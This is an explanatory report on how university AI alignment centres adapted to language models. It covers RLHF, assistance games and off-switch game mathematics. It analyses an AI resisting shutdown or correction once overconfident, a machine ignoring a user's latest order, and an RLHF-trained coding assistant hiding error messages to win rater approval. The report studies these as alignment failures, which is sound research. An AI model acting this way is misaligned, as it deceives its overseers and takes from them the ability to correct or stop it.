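# How academic AI alignment groups founded before GPT-3 adapted to language models

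## The groups and their work before language models

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act on the intentions and interests of the people they serve. Even a very competent system can fail at this. For example, a program built to maximise the time people spend on a website may succeed and leave its users worse off. Alignment researchers worry most about systems more capable than their human supervisors, because people would then struggle to notice a wrong goal or correct it. Some consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI governance study and design the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

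Before 2020, five university centres worked on these questions or on related philosophical ones: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Most of what they wrote had little to do with language models, which soon came to dominate AI.

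### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns to predict text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. For a text x₁, x₂, …, training reduces the sum over all positions of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a term that is large when the network gave the true next token a low probability. No one has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. To generate text,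 the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

Pretraining alone doesn't produce an assistant. Given a question, a pretrained network may answer it or continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Post-training is the further training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. It often starts with imitation, in which people write good responses to sample requests and the developer trains the network to predict them.

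Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes next. The model writes two responses to the same request, A and B, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, normally with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling what the raters saw, so without the penalty the language model tends to drift towards strange responses that score well but that no rater would have liked. Even when this works, the model has learned to produce what raters prefer, which need not be true or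 good for them.

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters that could do many tasks, such as translation and simple arithmetic, from a few examples in its input, without further training. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, to the public. A researcher who turned to language models in 2021 was responding mainly to technical evidence. By 2023 students, journalists and governments were all asking about these systems, so a move made then is much weaker evidence of foresight.

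### Five centres around 2019

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was the most technical of the five. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, founded it at Berkeley in 2016, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five. Most of the money came as gifts from donor organisations and individuals. The centre aimed for provably beneficial AI, meaning systems that can be proved to benefit people under stated assumptions. Its members worked on machines that infer what people want from their behaviour, on machines that treat a stated reward as partial evidence of the true one, and on when a robot should disobey. They sent most of their papers to mainstream machine-learning and robotics conferences, because they wanted to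 change the foundations of all AI research and saw little use in persuading only a small safety community. The report is dated 30 September 2020, four months after GPT-3. Its future plans have six headings, including the theory of assistance games, cooperation among several AI systems and field-building, and none of the six mentions language models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with a mix of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. Its main early subject was the ethics of human enhancement. The focus shifted to AI after about 2011, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the case for AI risk to a wide public. The best single source on the institute is Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by a long-serving member who warns that his account is neither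 unbiased nor complete. Its dates and sums are more reliable than its judgements. The futurist James Martin provided the first funding, £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, through the Oxford school named after him. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second of which was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had received up to then. Just before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff. Some worked on technical safety, studying how to keep a superintelligent system isolated, how to make it accept interruption and correction, and how it might learn human values. A governance programme, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up in 2017, grew into the institute's largest team. FHI researchers also modelled races between AI developers and surveyed machine-learning researchers about when human-level AI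 would arrive.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded at Oxford in 2018, was hardly an AI group in 2019. Its philosophers and economists asked how someone with limited resources could do the most good. The main theme of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) is longtermism, the view that the value of what people do now depends chiefly on its effects on the very distant future. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues expected to stay with that theme for at least two years. The agenda's contents list includes discounting, moral uncertainty, catastrophic risk and intergenerational governance, but has no heading on AI. In its annual report for 2018–19, the institute noted that all its researchers with doctorates were philosophers and that it hoped to hire economists. It had £2.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and £3 million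 from private donors. Open Philanthropy described its main grant as general support over five years, and the institute planned to use part of it to hire three early-career fellows.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. According to an undated passage on its *About us* page, CSER had a full-time team of fourteen. AI was one of four research areas, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the management of extreme technological risk in general. According to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019), the AI work consisted of advice to a United Nations panel and to the European Union's expert group on AI, role-play exercises about AI futures with some participants from leading laboratories,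 and a safety workshop at a major AI conference that drew more than 20 papers. In the same six months CSER also worked on biodiversity economics and business-school rankings. It had a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust and matching gifts for 2019 to 2024, and in *Fundraising Success* its directors, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, thanked ten funders by name. CSER advised policymakers and brought people together, and had no technical programme on the scale of Berkeley's to rebuild when the technology changed.

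CSER also produced the proposal for its neighbour, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million over ten years, and the centre opened in October 2016 with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced the grant in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, saying that the centre would have about ten postdoctoral posts across the sites and would look beyond catastrophic risk to nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. Price, then its academic director, described ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Some were technical, such as aligning AI with human values or making machine learning interpretable; others dealt with democracy or the stories people tell about AI.

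The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 project of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, tested entrants' artificial agents on tasks in the style of animal-cognition experiments. The centre contrasted this design with most AI testbeds, where developers often draw the training and test data from exactly the same source. *The Animal-AI Olympics*, an article on the competition, describes human-like general intelligence as still "out of reach". Such statements were ordinary at the time, and this one gives some idea of how distant general systems seemed at the centre.

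The five groups shared people and money. Bostrom led the Leverhulme centre's Oxford branch and Russell its Berkeley branch. Price helped found both Cambridge centres. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been an administrator at FHI before he became CSER's first executive director. Open Philanthropy funded much of both Oxford institutes. Because of these ties, if several of the groups later moved in the same direction, that is weaker evidence than if unconnected groups had done so.

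### The agent with an objective

Much of the technical work at Berkeley and FHI started from the idea that an advanced AI would be an agent, meaning a system with a range of possible actions, beliefs about what each would lead to, and an objective that ranks the results. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value by that objective. In the usual version, the objective is fixed and the machine treats it as fully known. Russell called this the "standard model" of AI. His example was the software that chooses what people see on social media, which optimizes for "engagement" regardless of the effect on users or politics.

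Members of FHI had worked out what this picture implies for very capable agents. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent agent can have almost any goal, including harmful ones. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with quite different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. If both are right, an agent with a slightly wrong objective has a reason to stop people from correcting it, and it becomes urgent to research how to isolate such a machine or make it indifferent to interruption. This urgency depends on the system being that kind of agent.

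Russell's alternative changed the machine's objective, but the machine was still an agent that chooses its actions for their consequences. Its objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. It is uncertain what that future is, and treats human behaviour as evidence. The simplest formal version is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows at the start. The machine has reason to defer to the human, who may know something it doesn't.

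A pretrained language model fits either version badly. During pretraining, the network predicts existing text and a program corrects its predictions, which don't affect the next passage or anything else in the world. So pretraining gives the network no direct practice in steering events towards a result. It's also unclear what "the objective" would refer to. Developers minimise prediction error, but it doesn't follow that the network wants low prediction error, just as a species shaped by natural selection to reproduce need not think about reproduction. The model's writing does express goals, but they vary with the text, since the same network can continue a pacifist's letter or a general's memoir.

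Language models also change the starting point for learning human values. CHAI researchers often imagined a machine that starts with no information about a person's preferences and has to infer them from the person's behavior. A language model has already been trained on an immense amount of writing about what people want, regret and condemn. It may have learned from this writing that a parent who asks for a quiet house does not want the children removed. Much of the alignment problem for such systems is getting them to act on what they have learned.

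The earlier theory of agents always applied in part to language models, and it now applies more closely. RLHF brings back an explicit objective, the reward model, and with it the old problem that the objective imperfectly measures what people want. Developers have since trained language models to carry out long tasks with software tools, checking results and changing plans as they go, which is agency by any ordinary standard. A theorist who kept writing about agents after 2020 may therefore have been ignoring the new systems or may have been right about how they would develop, and we can't tell which from a list of publications.

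Not everyone at these centres assumed that advanced AI would be a single system with its own goals. At FHI, the engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it could take the form of many services for particular tasks, with little need for such a system.

### Pivot, extension, holding course, dispersal

This report uses four terms for what the groups did next. A pivot means that both a group's stated agenda and most of its new work move to language models. Extension means that a group keeps an earlier framework and applies it to language models, for example by analysing a conversation with a chatbot as an assistance game. Holding course means that a group continues its earlier agenda with little change. Dispersal means that staff leave and continue the group's work in other organisations.

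A pivot requires new work as well as a new agenda, because agendas are easy to rewrite. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI)'s *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, an undated later agenda, calls AI "a new focus area", a clear departure from 2019. GPI's output changed too. It lists thirteen philosophy publications under risks from AI, all dated 2023 or later. Yet at least four of them concern shutdown, or how to design an agent that will let people turn it off, a question that predates language models. *GPI Economics Research Agenda* (2024) lists AI as one applied topic alongside growth, population, inequality and catastrophic risk. GPI plainly turned towards AI, but it is less clear that it turned towards language models, as a pivot would require.

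Extension and holding course are easy to confuse because both keep the old vocabulary. The difference is whether a paper studies or experiments on a language model, or only mentions one in its introduction to show that the topic is timely. A journal article can appear years after its author began the project, while a job advertisement shows what a centre hopes to do in the next few years. Hiring is therefore often the earlier signal, provided the centre is free to hire. By Sandberg's account, FHI's faculty froze its recruitment and fundraising from 2020, so the absence of new language-model posts there is very weak evidence of what its researchers wanted.

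Identifying dispersal requires tracing what former members worked on after they left, since those who took unrelated jobs don't count. The clearest case is the governance team at FHI, which left the university in 2021 to escape administrative restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI itself shrank and closed in April 2024, while the new centre became, in Sandberg's judgement, one of the leading institutions in its field. Anyone who counted only papers with FHI's name on them would wrongly conclude that its largest line of AI research had faded after 2021, because the team continued that research at the new centre.

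## Assistance games and how they differ from training on human feedback

The Berkeley centre already had a theory of how a capable machine should treat the people it works for when it began working on language models. *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book for general readers, bases the theory on three principles: a machine should aim to help people, be uncertain what they prefer, and learn those preferences from their behaviour. Russell expects machines designed this way to act cautiously and let people switch them off. He describes them as provably beneficial "under some conditions", and most of the disagreement about the theory concerns those conditions.

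In the standard model, a machine gets all its information about the goal before it starts work. Under Russell's principles, it keeps learning about the goal while it works, from orders, corrections and people's ordinary behavior. The standard model is then a special case in which the machine starts with no uncertainty about the goal.

### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the principles a mathematical form, which most researchers now call an assistance game. It builds on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from someone's behaviour what reward the person seems to be maximising. That method has two flaws as a way to align AI. First, a robot that watches someone every morning might learn the person's desire for coffee and adopt it as its own, when the person wants the robot to fetch the coffee.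 Second, the method assumes that people do each task as efficiently as they can, but a person teaching a robot to make coffee will do inefficient things, like stopping to explain a step or to show where the spare supplies are.

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states s, each describing the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions aᴴ for the human and a set aᴿ for the machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
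- reward parameters θ, which encode what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value goes to both players;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ. The human sees θ. The machine doesn't, though it knows how likely each value was. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy πᴴ can depend on θ, whereas the machine's policy πᴿ can depend only on what has happened so far. The quantity that both players try to make as large as possible is their joint expected return:

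J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The reward parameters can be a set of tests that a finished program should pass, as well as a list of tastes. The example of the tests comes from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a later attempt to train assistants this way.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the machine to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes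 one of each, she gets only 1, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, because the total of 51 is then more than she would get by signalling a preference for either kind.

The same paper includes a simulation in which a demonstrator steers a robot around a grid, and then the robot acts alone from a random position. A demonstrator who simply collects reward heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who is trying to teach visits both rewarding areas. Over 500 random sets of reward parameters, the robot did significantly better on every measure when the demonstrator was teaching. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows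 that teaching helps but not how well real people do it.

### Reducing two players to one

Solving the game means finding the best pair of policies. The 2016 paper's method uses an imaginary coordinator who tells the machine what to do and gives the human an instruction for every possible θ. The number of possible sets of instructions grows exponentially with the number of goals, so three human actions and twenty possible goals give 3²⁰ sets, about 3.5 billion. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Their method also works for a human who isn't perfectly rational.

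Rohin Shah, who took his doctorate at the centre, and colleagues set out a simpler version in 2020. They held the human's policy fixed and looked only for the machine's best response to it. This makes the human part of the machine's environment, with behaviour that depends on θ. The machine is then the only agent, and it can observe s but not θ. Theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a type of problem they had studied for decades.

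The machine's work in a POMDP has two parts. First it keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible goal, and updates it after each human action:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

For example, suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a person wanting tea or coffee. It also assigns a probability of 0.9 that someone who wants tea will walk to the kettle, and 0.3 that someone who wants coffee will. When the person walks to the kettle, the probability of tea rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The machine then chooses the action with the highest expected return under the updated probabilities, accounting for information it may gain later.

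That last clause separates assistance from the more familiar plan of first learning a reward and then maximising it. Shah explained the difference on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all of them. An assisting robot can plan to make the crust now, ask about the filling when she gets home and then finish the pie. A system that learns first and acts second can't form this plan, because it has to ask all its questions before it starts baking. It would also ask many pointless questions, such as what colour Alice would paint her house, which an assisting robot has no reason to ask if it knows it will never do any painting. An assisting robot can also learn and help in the same episode, for instance by fetching the mixing bowl when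 it sees her collecting ingredients.

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), on assistants for people who find that evaluating proposals takes effort, makes the same distinction. It distinguishes its method from active reward learning, in which a system chooses questions to learn a reward, by how it couples inference with control.

These advantages assume that the machine solves the problem exactly. Shah was clear that this is feasible only in small cases, because it requires a probability for every goal Alice could have. The best response to a fixed human also differs from what two real players would do, because people change their behaviour as they get used to a machine. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version of this problem, where both players learn over many rounds, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). After each round the assistant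 sees the two actions and the reward, but not θ, so it can't work out what another action would have earned. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the repeated game, measured against the best joint policies in hindsight, and proves fundamental limits on learning in a harder, adaptive setting.

### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being turned off because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the theory of assistance games to this problem, using a game of one or two moves. The machine can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off.

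Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the machine has only the probabilities. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a human who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine waits because its objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, and her decision provides information about them that it lacks.

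Now suppose she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Blocking some good actions reduces their contribution to 6(1 − e), and allowing some bad ones subtracts 8e, so waiting is worth 6 − 14e. Waiting still beats the alternatives as long as e is below 3/7, about 43%. If she decides by tossing a coin, the value of waiting falls to −1, and the machine does better to switch itself off.

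Then let the machine be certain that the action is worth +10. Acting is worth 10. Waiting is worth 10(1 − e), which is exactly 10 if the human never errs and less than 10 if she ever does. Its reason to defer has disappeared. Even well short of certainty, a fairly low rate of human error can be enough to tip the balance:

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
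|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The general theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the machine's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. This is the old result in decision theory that free information never hurts, applied to the information in the human's choice of whether to use the switch. If the switch went off at random, the machine would learn nothing from it and wouldn't have this reason to leave it alone.

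A fixed error rate is cruder than the model in the paper, where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10 she would allow the good action in our example 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so that waiting is worth about 3.4. For a machine whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive its incentive to wait, compared with the better of acting and switching off:

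Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. So the incentive grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the action's value. It shrinks when the machine estimates that the action is very good or very bad and expects the human to overrule that estimate.

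It isn't always bad for the incentive to vanish. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. But it is hard for designers to match a machine's uncertainty to the evidence. A machine that is too certain for its evidence will resist correction, but making it too uncertain leads it to make worse choices. In the paper's simulations, performance fell more steeply with added uncertainty when the machine had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the idea to a general assistant.

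Later work has kept the basic result while loosening its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the machine's choice to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the machine a message and has no incentive to lie. Even so, a machine has less reason to defer to a person if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

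### The same problem under RLHF

RLHF also starts from the observation that people can't write down exactly what they want, but it gives the human a different role. Raters judge finished responses, and the language model then trains against a reward model based on their judgments, with no person present. The person who later uses the language model is usually not one of the raters. In an assistance game, the human acts alongside the machine throughout, and anything she does can be informative. For example, a programmer who deletes a suggested line gives her assistant evidence about the program she wants.

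The reward is also different. RLHF rewards a response according to the rating that the reward model predicts, while an assistance game rewards both players according to θ, regardless of what the human thinks of the result. Suppose a coding assistant can't fix a bug but can hide the error message, and a hurried rater approves. RLHF will strengthen that behaviour. In the game, hiding the message earns nothing because the program still fails the tests that θ encodes. Laidlaw and colleagues, who advocate assistance games, count the removal of such incentives to deceive among the games' main advantages. But they are comparing an ideal with a working method, since nobody can calculate the reward from θ outside a simulation. Any real training procedure needs a measurement to stand in for θ, and a machine may learn to exploit that measurement as well.

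The third difference is how uncertainty about the goal is handled. In the usual procedure, the reward model gives each response a single score, even if the raters disagreed. A reward model that learned the average value of the action in the off-switch example would score it at −2, and the language model would learn to avoid it. Asking first would be worth 6, but a rater can only give credit for this by judging the whole exchange, including the question, the reply and the outcome. A rater who sees one turn sees only that the model asked a question when it might have answered. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that scoring single turns discourages clarifying questions and hedged replies. Raters can choose to reward good questions, and developers can show them longer conversations. The model then learns to ask in situations where raters liked being asked. This may look the same as asking because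 the answer is valuable, at least until a situation comes up that is unlike any the raters saw.

Despite these differences, RLHF is close to an assistance game with most of the interaction removed. In a two-phase version of the game, the machine first shows the human pairs of responses, and she can only pick one from each pair. The machine models her choices with the logistic rule that RLHF uses for its raters. This is the same curve as the erring human's in the off-switch game, with the difference between two scores in place of U. In the second phase, the machine acts and the human does nothing. No more evidence will arrive, so the machine gains nothing by keeping track of its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that its best policy in such a phase is to maximise the average reward under its final belief. Replacing that average with a single best-fitting reward model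 gives the core of RLHF. Shah and colleagues proved more generally that learning a reward and then acting on it is equivalent to two-phase assistance with communication only in the first phase.

Real RLHF also departs from this picture by pooling many raters into one θ and by adding a penalty, absent from the game, when the model drifts from its starting point. The most damaging restriction is that the human is silent in the second phase, because real users complain and rephrase, and a chatbot usually responds sensibly. The two-phase mathematics doesn't account for that skill, which the model must have learned from pretraining, from imitating good conversations or from raters who judged several turns at once.

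On TalkRL, Shah distinguished how developers train a system from how the finished system behaves. Training on human feedback could produce a model that treats the user's goal as unknown and looks for evidence about it, or one that settles on a guess and pursues it. Only experiments on trained models can show which kind a training run has produced, and the Berkeley centre's researchers later took up such experiments.

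### When the machine's model of people is wrong

A machine can learn people's preferences from their behaviour only if it has a model of how that behaviour depends on their preferences, and it can't learn that model from behaviour alone. Lawrence Chan, who began as an intern at the centre in 2017, explains why in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. Any behaviour can express a preference, a bias the person would show whatever they wanted, or a mixture of the two. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people are approximately rational and make random errors.

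In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied what assistance games imply about obedience. In Russell's summary, the machine that serves people best is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Suppose someone who gives the wrong order 20% of the time has asked for A four times and now, in the same situation, asks for B. If her errors are independent and her wishes haven't changed, the odds that she wants A are 64 to 1 (4³ to 1), so a machine that ignores the latest order will nearly always serve her better. Russell concludes that the economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

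But if she has changed her mind deliberately because she just learned something about A, the machine will make the same calculation and confidently do the wrong thing. Ryan Carey developed this objection in 2018, with examples in which a programmer's mistake about the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Russell's progress report acknowledges that a machine can still resist shutdown if it starts with the wrong prior and comes to believe falsely that it knows exactly what people prefer. The report calls the off-switch game a partial solution, useful in part because it shows which assumptions the result depends on.

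One reply is to use better models of people. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know what they want, and studies a robot helping someone who finds out what she likes only by trying things. A machine can also allow for mistakes without knowing their exact form. In the 2016 grid simulation, the robot did best when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately rational. It learned nothing when it modelled her behaviour as random, and it couldn't tell many different goals apart when it modelled her as perfectly rational.

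Such models cover more cases but are harder to solve. In Chan's version, the robot needs a belief about the human's belief about her own reward, which made the problem far too hard for the exact methods of the time. A richer model can also still be wrong. The same progress report describes some misspecification as more or less inevitable when machines learn goals from people's physical behaviour, so a proof that assumes a correct model will not apply to the machines people actually build.

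### Deference that runs out

In the off-switch game, the machine defers to the human because it can still learn from her whether its action is good. Critics object that it will eventually learn enough to stop deferring. Suppose the human who errs 10% of the time faces the same kind of action repeatedly, and her errors are independent. The machine starts with a 0.6 probability that the action is good, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the odds rise ninefold each time she allows it. If the machine judges each decision on its own, it stops deferring once the odds pass 18 to 1. One approval raises them to 13.5 to 1 and a second to more than 120 to 1, so the machine stops deferring after two approvals.

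If the machine's model is right, its owner would want it to stop asking for permission eventually, since an assistant that never stops asking is a nuisance. The objection therefore matters mainly when the model is wrong. It is serious then, because the machine can become certain of an error before anyone notices it. The incentive to defer can't serve as an independent safeguard against mistaken beliefs, because it comes from those same beliefs.

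Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch can still be useful when a machine knows someone's preferences completely. The person may know a fact about the world that the machine lacks, and so foresee a disaster that it doesn't. This helps only while people know things that their machines don't, which is harder to count on as machines become more capable. Designers could also keep a machine permanently less certain than its evidence warrants, though this would make it less useful, as described above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the original game is limited because the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. A machine that could learn about the goal elsewhere might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

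### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton question whether machines should aim at preferences at all. They argue that a preference ranking leaves out the values and reasons behind it, and that people may hold values they can't rank on a single scale. They would rather align a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. Under such standards, an AI medical assistant might have to answer a patient honestly even if the patient would prefer a comforting answer.

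Shah found a related problem in his work on inferring preferences from the state of the world. He said on TalkRL that a robot observing how rich countries spend their money would infer that they care a lot about feeding their own citizens and only a little about hunger elsewhere. He thought this accurately described what those countries care about, judging by their actions, but that it was perhaps not what anyone would want a machine to learn.

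A defender of assistance games can answer that θ may encode anything, including the standards of a profession or what someone would want after reflection. I think this answers the narrow charge that the mathematics can represent only cravings and tastes.

Someone still has to do the harder work of specifying how a person's behaviour relates to those standards, and a model of that would be more speculative than a model of tea and coffee drinkers. The standard game also keeps θ fixed, although people's wishes change and an assistant may help to change them. If a user wants something different after months with an assistant, the theory doesn't specify whether the earlier or later wish should count.

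The basic assistance game has one human, but a society has many people with conflicting wishes. The one human can stand for humanity only if someone has already settled how to combine everyone's preferences. Russell treats this problem as largely open. He lists some early results, including one that extends the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining preferences to cover people who disagree about the facts.

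### What language models learn from text

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the assistance game, the most impressive AI systems were ones that played games, such as AlphaGo, and they contained no information about people. Chan recalls a naive plan from that period to collect a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning to extract a reward function from it, and train a machine to maximise that function. GPT-2 appeared a month after he posted his paper. Pretraining on the same record turned out to teach models a great deal about what people want, without anyone having to infer a reward function or solve a game. On TalkRL, Shah gave the example of irony. Nobody could write a program by hand to detect it, but a model trained on internet text might well learn the concept, and a designer could then use it in a reward.

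In the terms of an assistance game, pretraining supplies a good starting distribution over θ. This weakens one argument for such games, that machines would otherwise have no way to learn what people care about. But a machine still needs a way to decide how to act on that information. A model may predict that 60% of the people who make a certain request want one thing and 40% another, and it still has to decide whether to guess or ask this particular user.

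The more damaging problem for the theory is that developers don't write a language model's internal reasoning. The theorems describe a machine that holds explicit beliefs about θ and chooses the best action given those beliefs. Developers of language models instead adjust a network's parameters until its outputs on the training examples are satisfactory. Many different internal procedures could produce those outputs, and only some would keep track of uncertainty about the user's goal. The theorems therefore give no assurance about a language model, because it may not keep track of that uncertainty.

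By 2022 the default method was RLHF, which is much cruder than assistance games and has no human acting alongside the machine. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory either. He bases this partly on his own paper, which almost nobody in AI safety built on. Shah, by then at DeepMind, still believed that AI systems should combine learning about people's goals with acting on them, and he planned to keep arguing for this there. He did not plan to do more research on the mathematics. He said others could still look for algorithms that solve the game directly, but he expected that work to have less effect.

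## Attempts to scale assistance games to practical assistants

For nearly ten years after the 2016 paper, researchers solved assistance games only in toy versions, with around ten possible goals on small two-dimensional grids where a player might collect lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, attribute this to two obstacles.

The first problem is planning. An assistant that doesn't know the goal has to consider what it might learn as well as what it might do. If it has ten possible actions and the human can respond to each in ten ways, there are 100 possible futures after one step and a million after three. The assistant must also evaluate each future under every goal it still considers possible.

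The second obstacle is the need for a model of the human. Training in an assistance game takes far more interaction than real people could supply, so a program has to play the human and respond to the assistant. The assistant learns to interpret that program's behavior, and will misread real people who behave differently.

### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues published AssistanceZero, a method that addresses both obstacles in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The human player can see the blueprint of a house, but the assistant can't. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 actions when every location and block type is counted separately, although most are impossible at any given moment.

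The reward parameters θ are the whole blueprint, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. The houses were built by people for an earlier study, so they have ordinary walls and roofs, and a few blocks of a wall are good evidence about the rest. The assistant needs little information for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation that the human has outlined, but much more to add the final decorations.

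Both players receive the reduction in distance to the goal:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s is the world before the two players act and s′ the world afterwards, and d is the smallest number of placing and breaking actions that would turn a world into the blueprint. A correct block therefore earns +1 and a wrong one −1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.)

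Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO lets the assistant act, measures the reward that follows, and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it built 0% of the house when it had to help a simulated human without seeing the blueprint.

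The reward was too noisy for the assistant to learn from. Early in training, the blocks it placed were mostly wrong and lost a point each, while waiting lost nothing. The score also depended on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint was sometimes wrong. The clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

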